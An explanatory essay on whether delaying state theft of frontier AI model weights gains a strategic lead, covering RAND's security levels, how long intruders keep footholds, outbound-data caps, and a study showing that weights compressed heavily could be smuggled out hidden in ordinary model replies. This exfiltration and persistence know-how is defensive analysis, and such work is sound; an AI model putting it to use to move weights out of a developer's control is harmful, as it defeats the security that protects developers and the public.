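# Does delaying the theft of frontier AI models buy a strategic advantage? The objections and the replies

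## What is delaying the theft of a model supposed to achieve?

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which encode what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, whether or not it has been released. Its weights are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and most of the discussion is about China's.

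Many proposals for guarding model weights aim only to delay their theft, because a determined state may eventually steal them anyway. Critics reply that a later theft is hardly better than an early one.

### Why a state would want the weights

Most plainly, delaying theft is supposed to stop a thief from getting a model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, which is how its weights are arranged in a network, but the report suggests that an attacker might be able to work this out from the weights themselves.

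*Dave Banerjee's Shortform* rejects several possible motives for a government to steal a model. A state that tried to sell public access to a stolen model would probably lose money, because it could not match the developer's chips and scale. It would also learn little about how to build the next model, because the weights reveal little beyond the architecture unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents.

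Two motives are more plausible. A thief can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, then use it for weapons development or mass surveillance. A thief who takes an unreleased model may also get a research tool that nobody else has. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and perhaps take the lead. He suspects a model without this effect may not be worth much to a state. The value of a theft therefore depends heavily on which model the thief takes, and when.

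Weights are also easier to protect than most secrets, because they are stored in data centres as one huge file that few people ever need to copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the unpublished methods behind a model, which are held in code, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

### Why a stolen copy cannot be recalled

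An incident at the developer Anthropic in April 2026 shows the difference between using a model without permission and having its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own report, recounts how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a vendor's platform to obtain a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models. The key worked for about two weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the general public. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the contractors never obtained the weights, they could not keep using the model once Anthropic cut off their access.

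No such remedy exists for a stolen file, because the thief can copy it and run it on their own machines, beyond the developer's monitoring. Detection also has limited use. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and use it to recognise a stolen copy posted online. That would prove the theft but not undo it, and it wouldn't help against a state that kept its copy private. A defender can therefore mainly affect whether and when the theft happens.

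### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. But RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Nobody has publicly attributed either leak to a state.

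In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026), had made a similar charge. Neither accusation concerns stolen weights. Former officials have warned about espionage more broadly, telling the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

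The lack of a confirmed theft should give little comfort. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone finds them. A thief would also have reason to stay silent, since exposure would damage it diplomatically and push developers to tighten their defences. The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against a theft, because a company that already had the weights of the best American models would have less need to harvest billions of tokens of their output. However, a state could steal a model and keep it from its own companies.

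### RAND's five security levels

Most writers on the subject describe a developer's defences with RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. The budget and staff figures below come from Dean's (2025) summary in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which the United States and China race to automate AI research.

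| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Up to $10 million, about a year, about 100 people |
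| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

The same state can appear in both of the last two rows, because SL4 and SL5 differ in how badly the state wants the file. So a developer can become less safe, even with unchanged defences, if its models become more important.

Each security level also demands much more of the defender than the last. RAND's benchmark requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights must also be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world except when the model is in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and it defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought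 no system could ever be much of an obstacle to the strongest states.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Outside estimates have risen by about one level in two years. Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 at the end of 2024, assuming that around a thousand of their employees could work with the weights directly, and thought Google might be at SL3. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 available to US developers, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. By 2026, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed them broadly at SL3, with a few measures from SL4, such as machines that run only programs on an approved list.

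These are informed guesses, not audits. Companies' own claims vary in credibility. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible. It found xAI's claim to be secure against any motivated thief short of a state very implausible.

Anthropic's account of its own security deserves more weight, because a company that sells trust would rather not admit such limits. According to the summary of its August 2026 report, its protections target criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, and the company thinks no frontier developer can currently protect against these threats. It also expects protecting models to get harder, partly because new computing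 capacity is coming online at providers whose security is uneven.

The gap will not close quickly. Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026 that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done less work on the corresponding physical protections. It aims to finish its broad hardening programme by 1 July 2027. In the same document, it says AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the company would have a model well worth stealing some months before it finished the programme. Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to take a developer from SL3 to SL5.

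### Security as a length of time

RAND's short definitions of its security levels leave open how long a defence has to hold. Anyone using the levels for a forecast has to choose a length of time, and the choices people have made show that even very strong security is a form of delay.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "state-proof" security to mean an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years. He equates this roughly with SL5. Dean's forecast uses a shorter period. In it, a developer has reached a given security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing the weights in under two months.

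Dean's standard is easier to meet than Greenblatt's, even though his percentage is higher. To compare them, assume that an attacker's chances are the same in every two-month period and that the attempts are independent. A defence with a 95% chance of holding for two months then has a chance of 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%, of holding for two years. To reach Greenblatt's 80–90% over two years, it would need a 98–99% chance of holding in each two-month period. In real attacks, the chances change as intruders learn and defenders make repairs. Still, a claim that a model is "secure against China" means little unless it includes a time period.

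Some defences are delays in the most literal sense. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes, and one of the controls that Anthropic lists is a cap on how fast data can leave its systems. An intruder who wants to move a two-terabyte file out in two months has to send just under 0.4 megabytes every second. If a cap holds the intruder to a tenth of that speed, the job takes about twenty months, and the defender has twenty months in which to notice. (An intruder who finds a second way out, or carries off a disk, escapes the cap, which is one reason RAND wants several independent layers.)

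### The case for delay

Those who think delay is worthwhile usually begin with competition. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on AI Lab Watch, argues that if others can immediately steal AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, a developer cannot give much priority to safety without risking being overtaken. While the developer spends time on testing, the thief may use the same model to keep advancing. If the weights are secure, the developer has a lead, meaning the time between one side having a capability and its rival having it, and can use some of that time to be cautious.

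The lead could also be used to strengthen defences. Anthropic did this on a small scale before releasing Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It set up Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, and held the model back from general release until further safeguards were ready. A theft during that time would have given an attacker the same abilities before the repairs were finished. *Closing the AI Security Gap* predicts that the problem will be worse in biology, where detecting threats and deploying countermeasures both take longer to scale up.

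The third use is diplomacy. A government whose rival is still some way behind can offer its own restraint in a negotiation, and has time to work out how each side would check on the other. Once both have the same model, that offer is worth less. Dean adds that the stakes may grow because a lead can compound when AI speeds up AI research, so a month's head start may later become an advantage of more than a month.

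Delaying theft would let developers and governments slow down, test, patch and negotiate, but it does not guarantee that they would do so. If they used the extra months only to race further ahead, they would extend their lead without gaining the safety that supporters of delay had in mind.

### The arithmetic of a lead

How much lead does a given delay buy? A simple calculation helps, and later sections use it too. The numbers are invented for illustration.

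Start the clock on the day the leading side has a new model. The rival can get the same capability in two ways. It can build an equivalent itself, which takes a period called the catch-up lag. Or it can steal the weights and then spend some time getting the copy to run and putting it to use, the adaptation time. The rival has the capability at whichever date comes first:

rival's date = the smaller of (catch-up lag) and (theft date + adaptation time)

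Suppose the catch-up lag is six months, about the lead over China that Dean assumed in 2025. If the rival steals the model at month 1 and takes one month to adapt it, it has the capability at month 2, four months sooner than it would have on its own. Now suppose better security delays the theft.

| Delay to the theft | Theft happens at | Rival has the capability at | Lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|
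| None | Month 1 | Month 2 | 0 months |
| 3 months | Month 4 | Month 5 | 3 months |
| 4 months | Month 5 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| 12 months | Month 13 | Month 6 | 4 months |

In this example, each month of delay adds a month of lead, up to four months. Preventing the theft for longer, even forever, adds nothing, because by month 6 the rival has built its own model and no longer needs the stolen one.

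The most that security can gain depends on the assumptions. If the rival needed 24 months to catch up on its own, the same 12-month delay would gain the full 12 months. If adapting the stolen model took four months instead of one, an undefended theft would let the rival catch up in month 5 instead of month 6, so even the best security could gain only one month.

The calculation treats one model in isolation, fixes in advance dates that nobody knows, and assumes that the rival does nothing in response to better security. Most of the objections attack one of its terms or one of these simplifications:

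- An intruder who gets in once may keep a foothold, hidden access that lasts over time, and so take every later model soon after it is finished.
- A patient state may leave the early models alone and save its access for the decisive model, the one that would do most to settle the contest.
- The catch-up lag may be so short that even perfect security gains very little.
- Distillation and leaked research methods may shorten that lag further, however well the developer guards its weights.
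- A few months of lead may be worth little, or a stolen copy may be of limited use to a rival that lacks the chips to run it widely.
- Partial security may make developers and governments feel safer than they are, so that they take risks they would otherwise have avoided.
- A rival that can no longer steal may turn to sabotage or attack.
- Weak security may even be useful, if a developer that expects to lose its model to a thief has less reason to race for it.
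- Strong security may slow the developer's own research, and so eat into the lead that it was meant to protect.

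## Does an intruder who gets in once get every later model?

A lead is easiest to calculate for one model at a time, but frontier developers finish a new model every few months. Critics of delay argue that this makes a late break-in almost as useful to the thief as an early one. They say the hard part of a theft is getting in: finding a flaw, recruiting an employee, learning how the developer's systems fit together. In their view, an intruder who gets in once and keeps access can take each later model with little extra effort.

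Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and better security delays the break-in by a year. The thief misses three models, then gets each new one soon after completion, just as it would have without the extra security. Because models keep improving, the three it missed are probably less useful to it than the later ones.

### What a single break-in yields

How many models the thief gets depends on how well its foothold survives. Let p be the chance that the foothold lasts from one model to the next. Once inside, the thief takes one model for certain, a second with probability p, a third with probability p × p, and so on. If the models keep coming, the expected total is

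1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

With p at 0.8, the thief expects five models. At 0.5 it expects two.

This formula does not include the date of the break-in. If p is 0.8, a thief who gets in a year late still expects to steal five models, though they will be later ones. Finding and removing intruders lowers p, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the expected number of stolen models from five to two, whenever the break-in happened. The critics therefore have a fair argument against spending everything on keeping intruders out, but a weaker one against security in general, because much security work consists of lowering p.

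Assuming an endless series of models also favors the thief. A race to automate AI research might be over within a few generations, in which case even a temporary delay would deprive the thief of a large share of the models it could steal. If only three models matter, a thief who starts with the first expects to get 2.4 of them at p = 0.8 and 1.75 at p = 0.5. A thief who is locked out for the first two gets at most the third, though that would be the best of them.

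The formula also assumes, in the thief's favour, that taking a model leaves the foothold as safe as before. But the odds of keeping a foothold through a theft differ from the odds of keeping it through a quiet wait.

### How access outlasts a theft

Hidden software is the most familiar way for an intruder to stay in a network. Suspected Chinese spies have planted a program called BRICKSTORM in American law firms, software companies and other businesses, mostly on network equipment that ordinary security tools do not cover. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) report in *Another BRICKSTORM* that, in break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, the intruders typically worked through one infected machine and kept two or more others in reserve so that losing one would not lock them out.

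An intruder who uses stolen credentials leaves even less to find, because they log in as a real employee. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that has broken into American critical infrastructure, relies on valid accounts, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and US agencies.

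An intruder can also get in through a supplier. Starting in 2019, hackers believed to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates from the software company SolarWinds. Some 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them to exploit, controlling each attack by hand. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, estimates that the hackers had undetected access for about 14 months. He thinks AI developers are unusually exposed to this kind of attack because hardly anyone audits the built-in software of AI chips, and the programs developers use for training depend on a large amount of outside code.

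Finally, an insider provides access for as long as they keep their job. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies often enough that *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's investigations during 2025, counts them as a separate category. Half of those cases went unnoticed for more than 122 days.

### How long intruders have stayed

The Canadian telecoms company Nortel is a notorious case of long-term access. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in SecurityWeek's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Had Deep Access Inside Nortel for Nearly a Decade*, hackers got in with seven executives' passwords, including the chief executive's, in 2000 or earlier, and over the years downloaded research reports, technical papers and business plans. Nortel discovered the breach in 2004. Five years later, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for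 over 10 years* (2012), Brian Shields, who had led the internal investigation, found spyware in company laptops that was still sending data to servers near Beijing. Much of the story comes from Shields, and according to CTV News' *Hackers had widespread access to Nortel's network*, China's embassy in Washington replied that he had offered no proof that the hackers were Chinese.

The break-in at NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, is a closer parallel to stealing one model after another. A group known as Chimera was in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020, monitoring employees' communications and stealing chip designs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023). Citing Dutch press reports, Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers caught stealing chip designs from Dutch semiconductor firm NXP* says the intruders returned every few weeks to look for new data.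 This was typical of the group. Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms* reports that the security firm Fox-IT found the group had spent as long as three years in one victim's network, taking data out gradually. NXP told investors that it had learned of a compromise in January 2020 and had suffered no material damage.

More recent campaigns look similar. Yoder and colleagues found that BRICKSTORM's operators went unnoticed for 393 days on average. According to the advisory on Volt Typhoon, that group kept access to some networks for at least five years.

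Most intruders don't go undetected for nearly that long. In the 2025 investigations that Kutscher summarises, the median time before discovery was 14 days. But that figure mostly reflects criminals, who tend to strike quickly and make themselves known. The median for espionage was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median, from 11 days to 14, largely to intruders who hide for long periods.

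These times give a rough idea of p if we assume that a new model arrives every four months, that the developer is equally likely to find the intruder on any given day, and that the developer removes the intruder once it finds them.

| How long intruders stay hidden | Chance of lasting four months | Models the thief expects |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all intrusions) | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 50% | 2.0 |
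| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM) | 73% | 3.7 |
| 5 years (if Volt Typhoon's longest stays were the average) | 94% | 15 |

For p to be 0.8, an intruder would have to stay undetected for about 18 months on average. That is longer than the BRICKSTORM average but shorter than the stays at Nortel and NXP. On this evidence, a state that breaks into a developer with ordinary corporate security should expect to steal two to four models, so the claim that it gets every later model is an exaggeration unless the race is short.

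The true figures could be higher, since these are only the cases that somebody found. The NXP intrusion was discovered almost by accident. Van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* explains that Fox-IT noticed connections from NXP's addresses while investigating a break-in at the airline Transavia. If the same group had left the airline alone, it might have stayed in NXP's network for years longer. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects many organisations that look for BRICKSTORM's operators to find that the intruders have been in their systems for some time, according to The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM*.

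There are also reasons to doubt that one break-in would yield every later model. Nortel and NXP are famous partly because their intruders stayed so long, and neither had anything like the defences that frontier developers now claim. These durations also all measure access to a company's network, and an intruder who reads a developer's email for three years may never reach the machines that hold the weights.

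### Getting the intruder out

The obvious reply to the objection is to evict the intruder, but a company can discover a breach and still fail to do so, as Nortel did. An internal report found that Nortel did nothing to keep the hackers out except reset the seven passwords, which explains why Shields was still finding spyware in 2009.

More serious attempts can fail too. In one case that Yoder and colleagues describe, the intruders planted a fresh copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun its investigation, and set it to stay silent until a date months later. An investigator who checked for suspicious traffic during those months would have seen none from it. Kutscher writes that such software routinely survives the standard clean-up. Many companies also keep their network logs for only 90 days, so when an intruder has been inside for a year, the evidence of how it got in is usually gone,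 and the company cannot be sure that it has blocked that route.

A developer can avoid much of this by replacing its old systems with new machines and new accounts before it trains its next model. That deals with hidden software and stolen passwords without anyone having to find them all. But restoring old backups onto the new machines could bring the hidden software back. Mandiant's investigators found BRICKSTORM in some victims' backup files after the intruders had deleted it from the live systems.

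Rebuilding helps much less against the other two routes. A recruited employee will get an account on the new system like everyone else, and the developer will reinstall a compromised supplier's product with the rest of the equipment. Nevo's remarks about chips and training software suggest how hard the supplier problem is, since a developer can hardly rebuild without either.

Developers have some advantages over the companies in these cases. Few people need to copy the weights, so a developer can concentrate on cleaning and watching the machines that hold them instead of making every laptop in the company trustworthy. New models also often run in new data centres, where an old foothold may be useless, though Anthropic, as noted, worries about uneven security at the providers of that new capacity. Companies in general are also getting better at noticing intruders. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations,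 52% of victims found the first evidence themselves, up from 43% a year earlier.

NXP responded more thoroughly than Nortel did. It improved its monitoring and tightened controls on accessing and moving data within the company, according to Shilov in *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. The limits on moving data may be the bigger obstacle for a thief of model weights.

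### The file has to leave every time

An intruder who keeps access to the developer's network doesn't have to break in again to steal later models. But if the developer caps outgoing traffic, each theft still requires a slow transfer and brings a new risk of detection. This is probably the best reply to the objection that one break-in gives the thief every later model.

However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a thief may be able to shrink the file a great deal. Developers already compress models, but only to the extent that the models stay quick to run. A thief can compress much harder, because it can repair the damage later on its own machines. The method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest match from a shared list of typical patterns, so the thief only has to send the list and a record of which pattern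 goes where. The thief then rebuilds an approximate model and trains it briefly to recover what the compression lost.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models. They compressed the smaller one, which has 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They call this 16-fold compression, although those figures work out to about 14-fold. After the repair, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original model.

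The larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. Compressing it about fivefold lowered its score from 70.5% to 65.5%, and compressing it about tenfold lowered it to 48.5%. (Guessing would score about 25%.) Brown and colleagues gave this model only a twentieth as much text for the repair, so the result does not necessarily mean that bigger models are harder to compress. In a separate test on a model with 70 billion weights, they found that even compression of about 160-fold changed the weights very little. That test supports the upper end of their headline range, 16-fold to 100-fold. But they measured only how closely the weights matched, not whether the model still worked, and frontier models are far larger.

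Their claim that compression cuts a theft from months to days comes from a calculation about a thief who already controls the servers that answer users' requests. The thief cannot physically remove a disk, so the stolen data has to be hidden in ordinary-looking replies to accounts the thief controls. The theft takes as long as the size of the compressed file divided by the amount the thief can hide per day. They assume a 3.6-terabyte model, about the size of GPT-4, and a thief with 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of daily users. Their figures give the following times.

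| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |

So the "months to days" estimate applies to a service that sends out images. A thief hardly needs compression if the servers send voice. If they send only text, compression cuts the time needed to steal a model from over sixteen years to about six months, which is longer than many models stay at the frontier.

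The 32-fold figure also demands a lot of the method. The closest compression Brown and colleagues tested, 0.58 bits per weight on the smaller model, lowered its exam score from 56.5% to 48.4%. A thief who compressed the file this much to move it faster might therefore end up with a noticeably worse model, or need more time and chips to repair it. Compression makes the theft date earlier and the adaptation time longer, and both affect the length of the lead.

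The risk of each theft depends on how closely the developer watches. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives a thief an 83% chance of finishing the 188-day transfer unnoticed. That chance drops to about 35% if the thief is as easy to find as the spies in Mandiant's investigations, half of whom go undetected for at least 122 days. For the four-day transfer, the chance is above 97% at either detection rate. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out some of the risk to the thief, because sending more data and using the victim's own servers to compress the weights may both make the theft more conspicuous.

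Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that work on the model itself. Training a model to resist compression made little difference, adding 3–10% to the difficulty. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces copied on different days would not fit together, looked easy to undo at least in part. Watermarks worked better. A developer can easily mark each copy of the weights with a time and a location, and the mark survived further training, although they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Like a secret passphrase, the mark is useful only if the stolen copy surfaces, but the developer could then use it to identify which data centre to search for a foothold. Limits on outgoing data therefore remain the main way to slow each theft.

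### Why China steals only once in AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027 also depends on the answer to this question. In it, Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2 from a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, but never get its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. Some readers find this hard to believe because China already has informants inside the company.

In the story, OpenBrain closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres as a quick fix after the theft. Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, so another theft like the first would now take more than three months. A larger operation might still succeed, but US intelligence agencies are confident they would see the preparations.

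AI 2027 has China stop at one stolen model, but describes that choice as a toss-up and agrees that a second theft is very plausible. It gives two main reasons for the choice. OpenBrain and the US government could make another theft much harder and slower at little cost, and China, by then only two or three months behind, had little to gain from a theft that needed long preparation. Those two to three months are the catch-up lag in the earlier calculation. The theft alone would take longer than that, so China would have an equivalent model of its own before the stolen one arrived.

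Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before its release, now thinks China would probably have stolen the full weights again. He is more confident that it would have got the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. He has become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data, because developers have moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and he now expects thieves to be able to compress models further. He still thinks it plausible, though less likely, that China would manage only one theft.

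He also points out that the scenario has only three main models before December 2027, when OpenBrain reaches SL5, and that a spying operation that takes months can happen only a few times in such a short race. Two thefts would take two of the three models. Greenblatt and the authors therefore disagree only about whether China steals one more model or none.

That disagreement depends heavily on compression. If a thief could shrink Agent-3 sixteenfold without ruining it, a three-month transfer would take less than a week. Even if China needed another month to get the stolen model working, it would have it well before it could build its own, and the authors' second reason would no longer hold.

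OpenBrain could respond by restricting outgoing data still further. On Brown and colleagues' assumptions about accounts and hidden data, a 10-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold would take about 20 days to leave servers that send out text and images, but nearly three years to leave servers that send only text. They similarly suggest keeping the weights on servers that are physically separate from the systems that produce images and voice. But the three-year estimate assumes that the average user receives ten pages of text a day, which is a reasonable amount for a chatbot user, and AI agents can write far more. If the average user received a thousand pages a day, the time would fall to about ten days.

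## Would a patient state wait for the decisive model?

A state that risks losing its access with every transfer has a reason to make fewer transfers. It could save its access for the decisive model, which most writers think will be one that can automate AI research.

Critics of delay argue that if thieves wait for the decisive model, better security that makes theft come later on average helps little. A developer could go two years without losing a model and then lose the only one that mattered. Its defences have to hold in the few months after it finishes that model, and the thief chooses when to test them.

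Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, contains an early version of this idea. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He worried most that China would steal an automated AI researcher just as AI research was about to accelerate sharply, because China could then start the same acceleration itself and wipe out any American lead.

### The choice in AI 2027

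*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives China this dilemma. In mid-2026 in the story, Chinese intelligence wants OpenBrain's weights. Its hackers think they can steal them with help from spies inside the company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security will by then be too strong for them to breach.

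They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, with little attempt at secrecy. They take around 4% of the file from each of about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation lasts less than two hours. A monitoring system detects the transfer, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Russia tries to steal the model at about the same time but fails, because it waited too long and hadn't infiltrated the right places.

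The same Chinese spies, however, have been stealing OpenBrain's research secrets and some code for years, because small thefts are easy and hard to detect. So in the story, China waits only where a theft is likely to end its access.

Real thieves may have more chances than this. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee agrees that a thief might get only one chance, but he wouldn't be surprised if the thief got many, because security is hard.

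### A formula for waiting

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), worked out when an attacker should use a secret way into a target's systems, given that using it may reveal it. Their model has six terms:

- **s**, the stakes, is how much the attacker would gain by using its access now. The attacker knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely each level is in future.
- **T**, the threshold, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will act.
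- **G(T)** is the average gain when it does act.
- **S**, stealth, is the chance that the access still works in the next period after the attacker has used it.
- **P**, persistence, is the chance that it still works in the next period if the attacker has not used it.
- **w** is a discount for gains that come later. At 0.9, a gain next period is worth 90% of the same gain today.

The value of the access, V, is then

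V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The first half covers periods when the stakes are high enough to act. The attacker collects the gain, and keeps its access for the future with probability S. The second half covers periods when it holds back, gains nothing and keeps its access with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

and the attacker should choose the threshold that makes V largest.

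Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, where each year's roll sets the stakes. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth only 0.1, the attacker does best to ignore rolls of 1 and 2. If stealth rises to 0.7, it should act on every roll, because it loses so little by acting. Higher persistence favors waiting. When they set stealth at half of persistence and raised persistence from 0.1 to 1, the lowest roll worth acting on rose from 1 to 4.

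Waiting is also more worthwhile when the rare prizes are very large. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the attacker should wait for a higher roll. Stealing AI models might well resemble rolling this second die, if only one model can automate AI research.

### Have states been patient?

Axelrod and Iliev apply their ideas to four cases, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The attackers had good reason to strike as soon as they could. The worm's persistence was low because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and a patch could have ruined it at any time. It was also stealthy, escaping detection for 17 months, and slowing Iran's programme was worth most before Iran could build a weapon.

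Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but it was far from stealthy, and the company had cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute Iran's haste to the high stakes, since Iran wanted to show that it would not accept Stuxnet passively.

China's everyday spying on American companies fits less easily, because vigilant targets often discover it and the stakes are only moderate. One suggested explanation is that China expected its access to expire soon anyway, or expected some careless targets not to notice for years.

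Axelrod and Iliev's last case is China's decision to cut off rare earth exports in 2010, while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain. Electronics makers need rare earths, and China controlled 97% of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. China could probably have kept this power over its customers for years, so Axelrod and Iliev think it should have saved the cutoff for a bigger dispute.

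None of these attackers waited. That is only weak evidence that states are impatient, because an attacker who is still waiting has not yet done anything we could study. Volt Typhoon may be such a case, since US agencies believe the group is keeping its access to American infrastructure for use in a crisis. The rare-earths dispute is better evidence that states can be impatient, because China gave up a lasting advantage for a minor one.

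The case studies can't show that the formula is accurate, either. A University of Kent blog post on the paper describes the concepts as very useful but notes that the case studies never assign values to the variables. Nobody knows the stealth or persistence of a real foothold at an AI developer, so the formula is best used to find which assumptions lead a thief to wait.

### When the prize keeps growing

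Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, think "stakes" is too vague a term, because every situation looks high-stakes to the politicians involved. They also object that the model ignores losses, such as the diplomatic damage to the United States after Germany learned of the alleged tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. Their alternative gives the value of striking at time τ as

V(τ) = (wP)^τ × G(τ) + the sum, over all later times t, of w^t × {E[G(t)] × S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] × (1 − S^(t−τ))}

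Here G(t) is the gain at time t, L(t) is the loss (a negative number) and E is the expected value. The first part is the gain from the strike, reduced by the chance that the access fails before the attacker uses it. The sum adds further gains while the attack stays hidden and losses once the target discovers it. Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses are constant or shrink after the strike, the attacker should strike either immediately or never.

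The formula seems wrong not to multiply the later gains and losses by the chance that the access survives until the strike. As written, it counts them even for an attacker whose access has already failed. The now-or-never rule still holds for constant gains and losses once this is corrected. But the mistake may help explain why Paulson and Griffin find that persistence has little effect on the best date to strike when they re-examine China's everyday spying with gains that vary at random.

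Frontier models differ from both of these cases because they tend to become more valuable with each generation. A thief who can steal only once and ignores discounting should wait if the next model's value, multiplied by the chance of still having access when it arrives, is greater than the present model's value. The next model has to be worth only about 11% more if that chance is 0.9, but twice as much if it is 0.5.

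A thief that follows this rule literally may never steal anything. If every model is worth 20% more than the last and persistence is 0.9, the next model always looks like the better target, so the thief keeps waiting until it loses its access. To avoid this, it needs a deadline, such as the end of the race, the date by which it expects to have built an equivalent model itself, or the date when it expects the developer's security to improve.

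### A worked example

We can use Axelrod and Iliev's formula to compare a thief who waits for a decisive model with one who takes every model. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary model is worth 1 to the thief, a decisive model is worth 20, and each new model has a 10% chance of being decisive. A period is the time between one model and the next, and the thief does not discount future gains.

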